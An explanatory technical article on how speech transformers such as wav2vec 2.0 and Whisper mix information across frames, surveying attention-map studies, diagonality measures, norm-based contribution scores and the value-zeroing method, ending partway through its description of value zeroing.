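# Context mixing in speech transformers: what value zeroing and attention analysis show

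## How speech transformers combine information across an utterance

In the French sentence *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), the last word sounds the same as its singular. *Livre* and *livres* are both pronounced /livʁ/ because the plural *s* is silent. To spell the sentence correctly, a speech recognizer must therefore use another word, the determiner, which is /le/ in the plural (*les*) and /lə/ in the singular (*le*). *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with this sentence, calling *les* the cue word and *livres* the target word. Such pairs are common in French because, apart from some irregular forms, speech marks number only on determiners and pronouns, while spelling also marks it on nouns, adjectives and verbs.

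The transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, has also become a standard design for speech recognition. It represents its input as a sequence of positions, each with a vector of numbers. Each layer recomputes every vector using information from the vectors at other positions, a process called context mixing. In the French example, mixing has succeeded if some trace of /le/ reaches the vector from which the model chooses between *livre* and *livres*. Measuring mixing means finding which positions contributed to that vector, how much, and at which layer. Pasad (2025) observed in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* that the number of large speech models keeps growing while the understanding of what they have learned lags behind. Mixing scores are one tool for improving that understanding.

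### From sound to frames

Digital speech usually reaches these models as 16,000 numbers per second, far too many for a transformer to compare with one another. Convolutional layers, which compute each output from a short window of neighbouring inputs, shorten the sequence first. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses seven convolutional blocks to process the raw waveform, with step sizes of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. These multiply to 320 samples, so the blocks produce one vector every 20 milliseconds, and each vector covers 25 milliseconds of sound. Each of these time steps is called a frame.

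*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Whisper starts instead from a spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers follow, and the second halves the rate, again giving one frame every 20 milliseconds. Whisper pads short recordings with silence to 30 seconds, so its encoder always processes 1,500 frames.

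A text model typically represents a word as one or two tokens, but the average word in Mohebbi and colleagues' French recordings lasted 369 milliseconds and took up 19 frames. To measure how much one word contributes to another, an analyst needs to align the transcript with the audio using software, then pool the scores of several hundred pairs of frames.

Some mixing happens before the first transformer layer. wav2vec 2.0 encodes the order of the frames with an extra convolution, whose window is 128 frames wide, or about 2.6 seconds. Each frame can therefore take in information from more than a second away on either side, which in ordinary speech is enough to reach from *les* to *livres*. The later models HuBERT and WavLM have the same convolution. Attention maps do not show this mixing, and neither do scores that compare a transformer layer's output with its input. Whisper adds fixed position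 vectors instead, and each frame entering its first layer contains information from only about 65 milliseconds of audio.

### Inside one encoder layer

An encoder layer takes in the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, one per frame, and puts out new vectors $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_T$. The equations below follow the version in Mohebbi and colleagues, where LN stands for layer normalization, a rescaling of each vector to a standard mean and spread. The layer first computes a query, a key and a value for every frame by multiplying with learned matrices:

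$$q_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_K + b_K, \qquad v_i = \mathrm{LN}(x_i)W_V + b_V$$

No mixing has taken place yet, because each of these depends on a single frame. The attention weights then compare the query of frame $i$ with the key of every frame $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{T} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

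Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for a given frame are positive and sum to one. They fix the proportions of the mixture, while the values are its ingredients. Several attention heads, 16 of them in the large wav2vec 2.0, do this in parallel with separate matrices, and the layer adds up their results:

$$z_i = x_i + b_O + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

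Within the layer, information from frame $j$ enters the representation of frame $i$ only through this sum. Frame $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h W_O^h$, so a large attention weight adds little when the value vector is short.

The term $x_i$ at the front is the residual connection, which adds the frame's old vector unchanged and so works against mixing. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by splitting the attention block's output into a part from other positions and a part from the position itself, then dividing the first part's length by the sum of the two parts' lengths. In BERT-base, a text model, this share averaged 97 percent when they used attention weights alone. It fell to 85 percent when they included the length of the value vectors, and to 19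 percent when they also included the residual connection and layer normalization. The percentages may differ for speech models, but the residual connection in the equation above is the same.

Last comes the feed-forward block:

$$\tilde{x}_i = z_i + \mathrm{GELU}\left(\mathrm{LN}(z_i)W_1 + b_1\right)W_2 + b_2$$

GELU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. The feed-forward block processes each frame separately, so it adds no information from other frames. It can still amplify or cancel the information attention has just brought in, and in wav2vec 2.0 its two matrices hold about twice as many parameters as the whole attention block. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), an earlier paper by the same four researchers as the French study, gives this as a reason to measure context mixing by the output of the entire layer.

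### Two routes from frames to text

An encoder outputs vectors, and the simplest way to turn them into text is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training loss and output layer that need no decoder. A linear layer turns each frame's vector into probabilities over the letters, a word boundary and a "blank" that stands for no output. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks gives the transcript. The linear layer processes each frame separately, so for *livres* to be transcribed correctly, some frame near the end of the word has to favour the silent *s*, and the encoder layers below must have brought the evidence there. However, Baevski and colleagues obtained most of their results with a separate language model that took part in the decoding, and such a model can supply a plural the encoder missed. A correct transcript from a combined system is therefore weak evidence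 about mixing in the encoder.

Whisper has an encoder and a decoder of equal width and depth. The decoder writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), each step computes

$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, h,\, c)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $h$ the encoder's output and $c$ a set of prompt tokens, which for example name the language and the task. Each decoder layer contains two attention blocks. Self-attention reads the decoder prefix, the tokens already generated, and cannot look ahead. Cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's last layer.

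Whisper can get the plural from several places. By the time it has to spell *livres*, the decoder's prefix already contains *les*, which is unambiguously plural. Cross-attention could also draw on the frames where the speaker says /le/, or on the frames of *livres* itself, since the encoder may have already mixed the plural into them. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore scored mixing separately within the encoder, within the decoder and between the two. Radford and colleagues hoped the model would learn to use preceding text to resolve ambiguous audio, so in training they sometimes put the transcript of the preceding audio segment into the decoder's context.

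### The models and their training

The same few models recur throughout the research on context mixing in speech.

| Model | Type | Training audio | Transformer layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | self-supervised encoder | 960 or 53,200 hours of audiobooks | 12 or 24 |
| HuBERT | self-supervised encoder | 960 or 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 12, 24 or 48 |
| WavLM | self-supervised encoder | up to 94,000 hours, mixed sources | 12 in the base model |
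| XLSR-53 | self-supervised encoder | 56,000 hours in 53 languages | 24 |
| Whisper | encoder-decoder recognizer | 680,000 hours with transcripts | 4 to 32 in the encoder, as many in the decoder |

A self-supervised encoder learns from audio without transcripts. wav2vec 2.0 is trained with about half of its frames masked, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds. For each masked frame, the model has to distinguish the correct sound unit from 100 wrong ones taken from elsewhere in the same utterance. It learns the inventory of sound units during the same training. A masked frame contains none of its own sound, so the model can solve the task only by mixing in information from other frames. That information can come from nearby, because the middle of an average masked stretch is about 150 milliseconds from the nearest unmasked frame. For speech recognition, Baevski and colleagues then added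 a CTC layer and fine-tuned the model on transcribed speech.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) keeps this architecture and the masking but changes the target. A clustering algorithm sorts the frames into 100 groups by their acoustic features, and the model learns to predict the group of each masked frame. A further round repeats this with 500 groups formed from the model's own intermediate vectors. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds noise or a second speaker to some of the input but still trains the model to predict the labels of the clean main voice. It also changes the attention formula by adding a term to each query-key product before the softmax. This term depends on the distance between the two frames and on the content of the attending frame. Chen, Wang and colleagues reasoned that the same distance matters differently when one of the frames is silence.

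XLSR-53 is a large wav2vec 2.0 model trained on many languages at once (Conneau, Baevski and colleagues, 2020, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition*). A version fine-tuned for French with CTC is one of the two encoder-only models in the homophone study. XLSR-53 is easily confused with *XLS-R* (2021), a later family of models that covers 128 languages.

Whisper learned from internet recordings that came with transcripts. The supervision is "weak" because no one checked each transcript, although Radford and colleagues filtered them heavily and tried to remove machine-generated ones. However, according to *End-to-End Transformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition for Northern Kurdish* (2024), a later version, large-v3, was trained on five million hours of audio, some of it with transcripts generated by an earlier Whisper model.

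### One layer, or all of them

A score built on the equations above relates one layer's output to that layer's input, which by the middle of the network is already a mixture of information from different frames. Suppose layer 4 moves information about the plural from *les* to the first frames of *livres*, and layer 8 moves it from there to the last frame. The last frame now holds the plural, but no layer shows a strong link between that frame and *les*. Conversely, a strong link to a frame in layer 20 need not concern the sound that originally occupied that frame.

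Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed the effect in a six-layer text model that had to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced the input words one at a time with an "unknown" token, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the result with the attention weights of the position that made the prediction. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Their remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers:

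$$\tilde{A}_\ell = A_\ell\, \tilde{A}_{\ell-1}, \qquad A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I$$

where $W_\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ stands in for the residual connection. With rollout the correlation rose from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the last, though it varied a good deal from sentence to sentence. The equal split between attention and residual connection is an assumption, and the 19 percent that Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT-base is well below it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, and does not equate it with the exact course of the hidden vectors.

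A model that mixes little in each layer can still end up with heavily contextual representations, because the mixing compounds quickly. If each of 12 layers took 19 percent of a position's vector from other positions, and the retained shares multiplied as they do in rollout, only about 8 percent of the final vector would have stayed at its original position through every layer.

For speech, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025), in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, measured accumulated influence without going through attention at all. Their quantity is

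$$s(t,\tau) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_\tau} \right\rVert_F$$

the size of the change in $h_t$, the vector of frame $t$ at any chosen layer, for a tiny change in $x_\tau$, the input at frame $\tau$. It takes in every path through the layers below. The stretch of input where this influence is appreciable is the effective context, which may be much shorter than the whole utterance that the model could access.

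Several studies appear to conflict because some measure context mixing in one layer and others measure its accumulated effect. Once the representation of *livres* encodes the plural from *les*, the residual connection can carry that information to higher layers. A one-layer score may therefore drop in the upper layers while the accumulated influence of *les* stays the same. Researchers can correctly report that the upper layers hardly use context or that they contain a lot of it, depending on which measure they use.

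The measures fall into three families. Raw attention uses the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ directly. Norm-based measures use the length of the vector that each position contributes. The basic version is the attention norm, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} v_j W_O \rVert$, and extended versions include the residual connection and layer normalization. Intervention scores measure the effect of changing something in the input or inside the model. Value zeroing, for example, sets a word's value vectors to zero in one layer and compares that layer's output before and after, whereas silencing the word in the recording affects all layers together.

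## Attention maps of speech encoders, 2020 to 2022

To study how speech transformers use context, researchers first looked at raw attention weights. The model already computes them, and one head's weights for one utterance form a matrix that can be shown as an image. Each row of this attention map shows how strongly one position attends to every position in the utterance. A bright diagonal means that positions attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours, while a bright vertical line means that many positions attend to the same moment of sound. In *Self-Attentional Acoustic Models*, Sperber, Niehues and colleagues (2018) had already listed interpretability as a strength of self-attention and reported that the heads of their speech recognizer took on different, linguistically plausible roles.

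### Kinds of attention head

Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, sorted attention heads into three types. They trained three 12-layer encoders to reconstruct masked stretches of a spectrogram, with masks of 3, 6 or 9 consecutive frames, and gave each head three scores, which they averaged over many utterances:

$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{H}(\alpha_{i}), \qquad V = -\,\mathbb{H}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{i}\right), \qquad D_{\text{Yang}} = -\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} |i-j|\,\alpha_{ij}$$

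Here $\alpha_i$ is row $i$ of the map and $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, which is highest for a flat distribution. $G$ is high when each position spreads its attention over the whole utterance, $V$ is high when all positions concentrate on the same few columns, and $D_{\text{Yang}}$ is high when attention covers only short distances. Yang and colleagues ranked all heads on each score and called a head global, vertical or diagonal based on the score on which it ranked highest. *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences*, a 2024 study of English and Turkish, still used these types, though some heads fell between them.

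In the attention maps of some diagonal heads, the bright area broke into blocks whose edges tended to fall on phoneme boundaries. Yang and colleagues picked one such head from each model by eye and used it to segment recordings into phonemes. The three heads scored between 78.2 and 80.0 on a standard segmentation measure, against 76.7 for conventional acoustic features. Vertical heads tended to give especially high or low attention to particular sounds, such as silence or the consonants *s* and *sh*. The lines of the sharply focused diagonal heads all ran slightly to the left or right of the main diagonal. The shifts were larger in models trained with longer masks, possibly because those models must use sound from further away.

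To find out which heads mattered, Yang and colleagues set all the weights of selected heads to zero in the trained encoder, without retraining it. They then tested how well the resulting vectors worked for reconstructing the spectrogram, classifying phonemes and recognizing speakers, training new classifiers for the last two tasks. Removing the 24 most diagonal heads hurt performance on all three tasks. Removing vertical heads mainly hurt speaker recognition, and removing global heads did the least harm. Phoneme classification improved after removing vertical or global heads. Yang and colleagues could remove more than half the heads without a loss in performance.

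The same experiment provided early evidence that raw attention weights can be a poor guide to a head's importance. Yang and colleagues also ranked heads by their largest attention weight and removed them from the smallest up. For speaker recognition, this did more damage than removing the most global heads first. Some heads had large weights but no discernible function, while others that merely avoided certain sounds were useful.

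### Measuring diagonality

Research on supervised speech recognizers focused most on the diagonal of the attention maps. In *When Can Self-Attention Be Replaced by Feed Forward Layers?*, Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020) trained a recognizer with a 12-layer encoder on the Wall Street Journal corpus, 81 hours of read speech, and averaged its attention maps over a test set. Layer 1 attended widely and layer 5 more locally. In layer 12, two of the four heads put nearly all their weight on the diagonal.

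Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, then turned this visual impression into a number. For an utterance of $n$ positions, they defined the centrality $C_i$ of each row and took the average over rows as the diagonality $D$ of the map:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\,|i-j|}{\max_j |i-j|}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

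The numerator is the average distance over which position $i$ attends, and the denominator is the greatest distance available to it. Take a map with three positions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first position attends over an average distance of 0.2 out of a possible 2, so its centrality is $1 - 0.2/2 = 0.9$. The middle position also averages 0.2, but its greatest possible distance is 1, so its centrality is 0.8. The last position averages 0.5 out of a possible 2, which gives $1 - 0.5/2 = 0.75$. The diagonality of the map is the mean of the three centralities, about 0.82.

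The natural baseline for diagonality is about 0.56, the value for perfectly even attention in a long utterance. Lower values require a preference for distant positions. In the Wall Street Journal recognizer, layer 1 averaged 0.575, so by this measure it was hardly more local than even attention. Layers 2 to 5 averaged between 0.62 and 0.69, layers 6 to 11 between 0.80 and 0.84, and layer 12 reached 0.925. Heads within a layer could differ greatly. In layer 6, two heads scored above 0.98 and the other two below 0.69.

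Shim, Choi and Sung (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*, introduced a similar measure, cumulative attention diagonality. It adds up the share of attention that falls within a given distance of the diagonal, for every distance from zero to the length of the utterance. The integral simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CAD} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{|i-j|}{T-1}$$

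All three formulas therefore use the average distance over which positions attend but scale it differently, so values from different papers are not comparable. On the measure of Shim and colleagues, the small map above scores 0.85, and attention spread evenly over a long utterance scores about 0.67.

Shim and colleagues applied their measure to a 16-layer Conformer, a transformer with an additional convolution in each layer. They had trained it with CTC on 960 hours of audiobooks. Attention was wide in layers 1 to 8 and close to the diagonal in layers 9 to 16, with a clear break between the two groups.

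Shim and colleagues also examined what the lower layers attended to. Using phoneme labels for each position, they averaged the attention between every pair of phonemes. They excluded unbroken runs of the same phoneme so that attention between neighbouring positions would not be mistaken for attention to similar sounds. In the lower layers, positions attended to similar sounds elsewhere in the utterance: *s* to *z*, *b* to *p*, *m* to *n*. A simple classifier identified the phoneme correctly 53.8 percent of the time from the vectors entering the first layer and 81.7 percent of the time from the output of layer 8. Its accuracy fell above layer 8. They called the lower layers' behaviour phonetic localization and suggested that it evens out differences in pronunciation within the utterance. They called the upper layers' near-diagonal attention linguistic localization because they took these layers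 to be assembling sounds into text.

The evidence is stronger for the first label than for the second, because the phoneme pairs show directly what the lower layers attend to, while the linguistic role of the upper layers is inferred from short attention distances and falling phoneme accuracy. Attention to similar sounds is also not the same as resolving an ambiguity. It could sharpen the representation of the vowel that distinguishes *les* from *le* without carrying any information about number to *livres*.

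Two choices by Shim and colleagues also affected their maps. They removed silent frames and rescaled the remaining weights, because silence sometimes received so much attention that it obscured the rest. Their model also used a technique from *Weak Attention Suppression For Transformer Based Speech Recognition*, which trains the model to suppress attention to redundant frames.

### Training models with less attention

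If the top layers attend only to nearby positions, they may not need attention at all. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training recognizers with the top self-attention layers replaced by feed-forward layers, which do not mix information across positions. They used the Wall Street Journal and also Switchboard, which has 260 hours of telephone conversations. The table gives character error rates for the Wall Street Journal and word error rates for the two telephone test sets, all in percent.

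| Encoder layers | Wall Street Journal (eval92) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 self-attention | 3.5 | 9.0 | 18.1 |
| 11 self-attention, 1 feed-forward | 3.4 | 9.0 | 17.8 |
| 10 self-attention, 2 feed-forward | 3.6 | 8.9 | 17.6 |
| 9 self-attention, 3 feed-forward | 3.8 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| 10 self-attention only | 4.0 | 9.2 | 18.4 |

Replacing the top two self-attention layers with feed-forward layers barely changed the error rate, but replacing a third raised it. With six feed-forward layers, the Wall Street Journal error reached 4.2 percent. As the last row shows, leaving out the top two layers entirely did more harm than replacing them, so the model benefited from further processing at the top, but that processing did not have to mix positions. However, the differences among the first three rows are small, and the tables give a single figure for each design without showing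 how much results vary between training runs.

The diagonality scores fit these results only loosely. Zhang and colleagues attributed the worse results from replacing a third layer to the relatively low diagonality of layers 9 and 10 (0.805 and 0.801). However, layer 11, which they could replace, scored only 0.832, and layers 7 and 8 scored 0.843. They suggested replacing layers 7, 8, 11 and 12 while keeping attention in layers 9 and 10, but left that experiment for later. It would have tested whether diagonality predicts which layers can be replaced.

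Limiting attention in every layer raised the error rate more. In *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition*, Audhkhasi, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a 17-layer Conformer with the same attention window in each layer. On the harder of two audiobook test sets, the word error rate was 5.2 percent with full attention, 5.3 percent with 128 time steps on either side, and 6.5 percent with 16. On the easier set, it rose only from 2.2 to 2.4 percent. Wide attention seems to help with difficult speech, even if it is unnecessary in the top layers.

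Shim and colleagues reduced computation in another way, by letting several consecutive layers share one attention map. With four groups of four layers and twice as many heads per layer, the word error rate on difficult speech fell from 8.4 to 8.1 percent, and the encoder processed a 30-second recording almost twice as fast. Sharing maps hurt accuracy more in the lower layers. The error rate was 8.6 percent when the first eight layers shared one map and the rest shared two, compared with 8.2 percent when the last eight layers shared one.

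### From weights to contributions

Attention maps leave out the value vectors. Audhkhasi and colleagues compared the eight heads in each layer of their Conformer by their attention weights and by their value vectors. They computed the cosine similarity for each pair of heads, squared it, averaged the squares within each layer and summed the averages across layers. The attention weights scored 6.37 and the value vectors 0.13. Identical heads would score 14.9, so the scores correspond to a typical similarity of about 0.65 between two heads' attention weights and 0.09 between their value vectors. Heads that often attended to the same frames therefore had very different value vectors.

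The contrast somewhat overstates how much the heads differ in content. Attention weights are never negative, which raises the similarity between maps. Each head also has its own value matrix, so two heads can encode the same information in different coordinates and still have dissimilar vectors. Still, the contrast does show that an attention map alone is not enough to determine what a head contributes.

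Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation*, brought the value vectors into the analysis. Their models translated English speech directly into German, Spanish or Italian text, with 12 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers. They measured contributions by vector length, with a method that Kobayashi and colleagues had developed for text models in which layer normalization follows the attention block. In the speech model the normalization comes first, so they rewrote the contribution of position $j$ to position $i$ as

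$$F_i(x_j) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\,W_V^{h} W_O^{h} \;+\; \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } j = i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and used its length, $C_{ij} = \lVert F_i(x_j) \rVert$, as the score. The residual connection thus counts as part of a position's contribution to itself. On this measure, the main diagonal accounted for about 65 percent of the total contribution in each layer, and all other positions together for about 35 percent.

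Alastruey and colleagues then looked for the narrowest window that would contain the important contributions in each layer. Starting from the main diagonal, they widened the window until the average contribution stayed below 0.01 over a distance equal to a tenth of the utterance. They set each layer's window to the mean width over 400 sentences plus one standard deviation. For English-German, the windows in layers 4 to 12 ranged from 5 to 21 positions. The convolutions before the encoder reduce the sequence to a quarter of its length, so at the usual spectrogram rate each position covers 40 milliseconds and the windows span 0.2 to 0.84 seconds. In the first three layers, 30 to 35 percent of the contribution fell outside the windows, so they kept full attention there.

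They then trained new models with local attention from layer 4 upward. Translation quality stayed the same. The English-German score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 22.53 with full attention and 22.49 with local attention. For Spanish the scores were 27.49 and 27.46, and for Italian 22.98 and 22.97. Each score is an average over five training runs, and the differences are well within the variation between runs, so this is the most reliable of the retraining results.

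Alastruey and colleagues also found that the same encoder's attention was about as local after training on speech recognition as after training on translation. They had expected translation to require more context because it depends more on meaning.

### What retraining can show

Zhang and colleagues concluded that self-attention is not useful in the upper encoder layers, and Alastruey and colleagues concluded that standard attention discards the weights their windows leave out. Their experiments show only that a model trained from the start with less attention can reach the same accuracy, so distant attention in those layers is dispensable. The experiments don't show whether the original model ignored distant positions, because training can compensate for a missing connection by moving the same information along another path.

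The contribution scores of Alastruey and colleagues suggest that their original model did not ignore positions outside the five-position window. In layer 4 of the English-German model, about 65 percent of the total contribution came from the main diagonal, 23 percent from outside the window, and about 12 percent from the four neighbours inside it. Roughly two-thirds of what this layer took from other positions therefore came from outside the window, and in layers 10 and 11 more than a third did. These figures may exaggerate the effect of distant positions, since many small vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel when the layer adds them up. Even so, the scores cannot show that the original model left this information unused.

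The windowed model had other ways to obtain distant information. Its first three layers could attend to the whole utterance, and in layers 4 to 12 information could pass from window to window, reaching up to 53 positions in each direction, or about two seconds. In Zhang and colleagues' recognizers, ten layers with full attention remained below the feed-forward layers, and the decoder still had access to every position of the encoder's output.

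Very different attention patterns can produce similar results. When Audhkhasi and colleagues penalized similarity between the attention maps during training, the similarity score fell from 6.37 to 0.41, but the word error rate on difficult speech only moved from 5.2 to 5.1 percent. In *Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) gave a self-supervised audio model attention weights that did not depend on the input. Phoneme and speaker classification remained comparable to a standard model's. If such different patterns work about equally well, equal accuracy after retraining is weak evidence of which patterns the original model had learned.

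Changing a trained model and measuring the damage is a more direct test. Yang and colleagues did this by removing heads, and again by blocking attention beyond a fixed distance in all heads. They found that moderate limits on distance could even improve the representations. However, they tested the models on spectrogram reconstruction and the recognition of phonemes and speakers, none of which requires a model to connect a word with its determiner. Overall error rates are also a poor measure of this ability, because writing *livre* for *livres* adds only one character error, and few words in an English test set depend on a distant cue in this way.

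### Which layers are local

The studies give four different accounts of where in the encoder attention is local.

| Study | Training task | Measure | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | reconstructing masked spectrograms | raw attention | all head types spread evenly over the 12 layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | speech recognition | raw attention | increasingly local from layer 1 to 12, with a dip at layers 9 and 10 |
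| Shim and colleagues | speech recognition | raw attention without silence | layers 1 to 8 wide, layers 9 to 16 local |
| Alastruey and colleagues | speech translation | norm-based contributions | layers 1 to 3 widest, layers 4 to 6 narrowest, then wider again |

The three supervised studies agree that attention is widest near the input. Their findings differ near the top, where Zhang and colleagues found nearly diagonal attention and Alastruey and colleagues found some of their widest windows. Much of the difference arises because diagonality measures distances relative to the length of the utterance. The average input in the translation data had 166 positions. Near the middle of such an input, attention spread evenly over the widest English-German window, 21 positions or 0.84 seconds, would look almost diagonal. Its centrality would be about 0.94, slightly higher than the 0.925 that Zhang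 and colleagues measured in their top layer. Yet that window would hold more than two average words from the French recordings, enough for a noun and its determiner. In layers 11 and 12, Alastruey and colleagues could see blocks that matched words in the spectrogram, and contributions passing between them.

Pictures of the maps can make attention look more diagonal than it is. Alastruey and colleagues noticed that some maps from the first three layers showed a clear diagonal line, although the layers scored low on diagonality. The remaining contributions were spread too thinly over distant positions to see easily, but together they made up a large share of the total.

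Yang and colleagues used raw attention, as Zhang and colleagues and Shim and colleagues did, but their results differ from the others. The training task is a likely reason. Yang and colleagues' models were trained to reconstruct sound and never produced text, so training did not push the upper layers toward units that follow one another from left to right. Evidence from music also suggests that the training task matters. In *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning* (2025), attention was local in the shallow layers and spread over the whole four-second clip in the deep ones, the reverse of the order in the speech recognizers. That model learned through a single token that summarizes the clip, which favors deep layers that gather information from the whole clip.

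## Value zeroing and the text experiments behind it, 2020 to 2023

While speech researchers were studying attention maps, researchers working on text models had begun to doubt that attention weights show what a model uses. Much of their evidence came from BERT, a text encoder that learns by predicting masked words. In 2019 Clark and colleagues found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and has no meaning of its own. Yet changing those weights did not change the words BERT predicted. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* cites several more experiments in which researchers removed or altered attention weights and the model did as well as before, or sometimes better.

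### The attention norm

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation based on the length of the value vectors. Their score, the attention norm, is $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, where $f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$ is the value vector after the output projection. A position with a large weight but a short vector therefore scores low. For a layer with several heads, the score is the length of the sum of the heads' weighted vectors for position $j$.

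They ran BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs to see whether the correction mattered. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average. Random variation of that size would do little harm, but this variation depended on the kind of token. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.34 for the token that opens every input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

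This cancellation fits an earlier proposal by Clark and colleagues. The weights in a row must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing is relevant. If it attends to a token with a very short vector, it adds almost nothing to the representation. Silence may serve the same purpose in speech. It received a great deal of attention in Shim and colleagues' recognizer, although attention weights alone cannot show what it did there.

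BERT also reduced the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank, which is higher for rarer words, had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight.

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models and used cross-attention to work out which German word corresponded to each English one. The attention norm gave alignments closer to human annotations than the attention weights did, on average over five training runs. Agreement with human annotators shows that a score is plausible but does not establish its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computes.

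### The context-mixing ratio

The attention norm covers only the sum that attention computes. In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues added the residual connection and the layer normalization that follows it in BERT. Layer normalization rescales the total vector, which seems to make it impossible to say how much each position contributed. However, for a total $y = \sum_j y_j$ it splits exactly:

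$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s(y)$ is the spread of the total's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Every part is divided by the same number $s(y)$, so the parts still add up to the output.

These parts give the context-mixing ratio, which sets the length of what comes from other positions against the length of what comes from position $i$ itself, including the residual connection:

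$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

This mixing share averaged 19 percent in BERT-base and 16 percent in RoBERTa-base, a model of the same design. Larger models mixed less per layer, averaging 15 percent in BERT-large compared with 37 percent in the very small BERT-tiny. Single positions in BERT-base ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent. Masked words, which BERT has to infer from context, took in relatively more context in the middle and later layers.

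Kobayashi and colleagues used the low ratio to explain why discarding BERT's attention patterns often did little damage. They left the feed-forward block for later work. A 2024 talk at NLPコロキウム, a Japanese seminar series on language processing, lists another paper by Kobayashi that adds this block to the norm-based analysis.

### How value zeroing works

Mohebbi and colleagues introduced value zeroing in January 2023, in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. Instead of splitting a layer's output into parts, they remove one position's contribution and let the layer compute the consequences. The procedure for one layer is:

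1. Run the layer as usual and store its attention weights and its output vectors $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_T$.
2. Choose a position $j$ and set its value vector to zero in all heads. Keep all queries, keys and attention weights as they were, including the weights on $j$.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer, with the residual connection, layer normalization and feed-forward block. This gives an alternative output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ for every position $i$.
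4. Compute the cosine distance between the two outputs, $C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i)$.
5. Repeat for every $j$, then divide the scores for each $i$ by their sum so that they add up to one.

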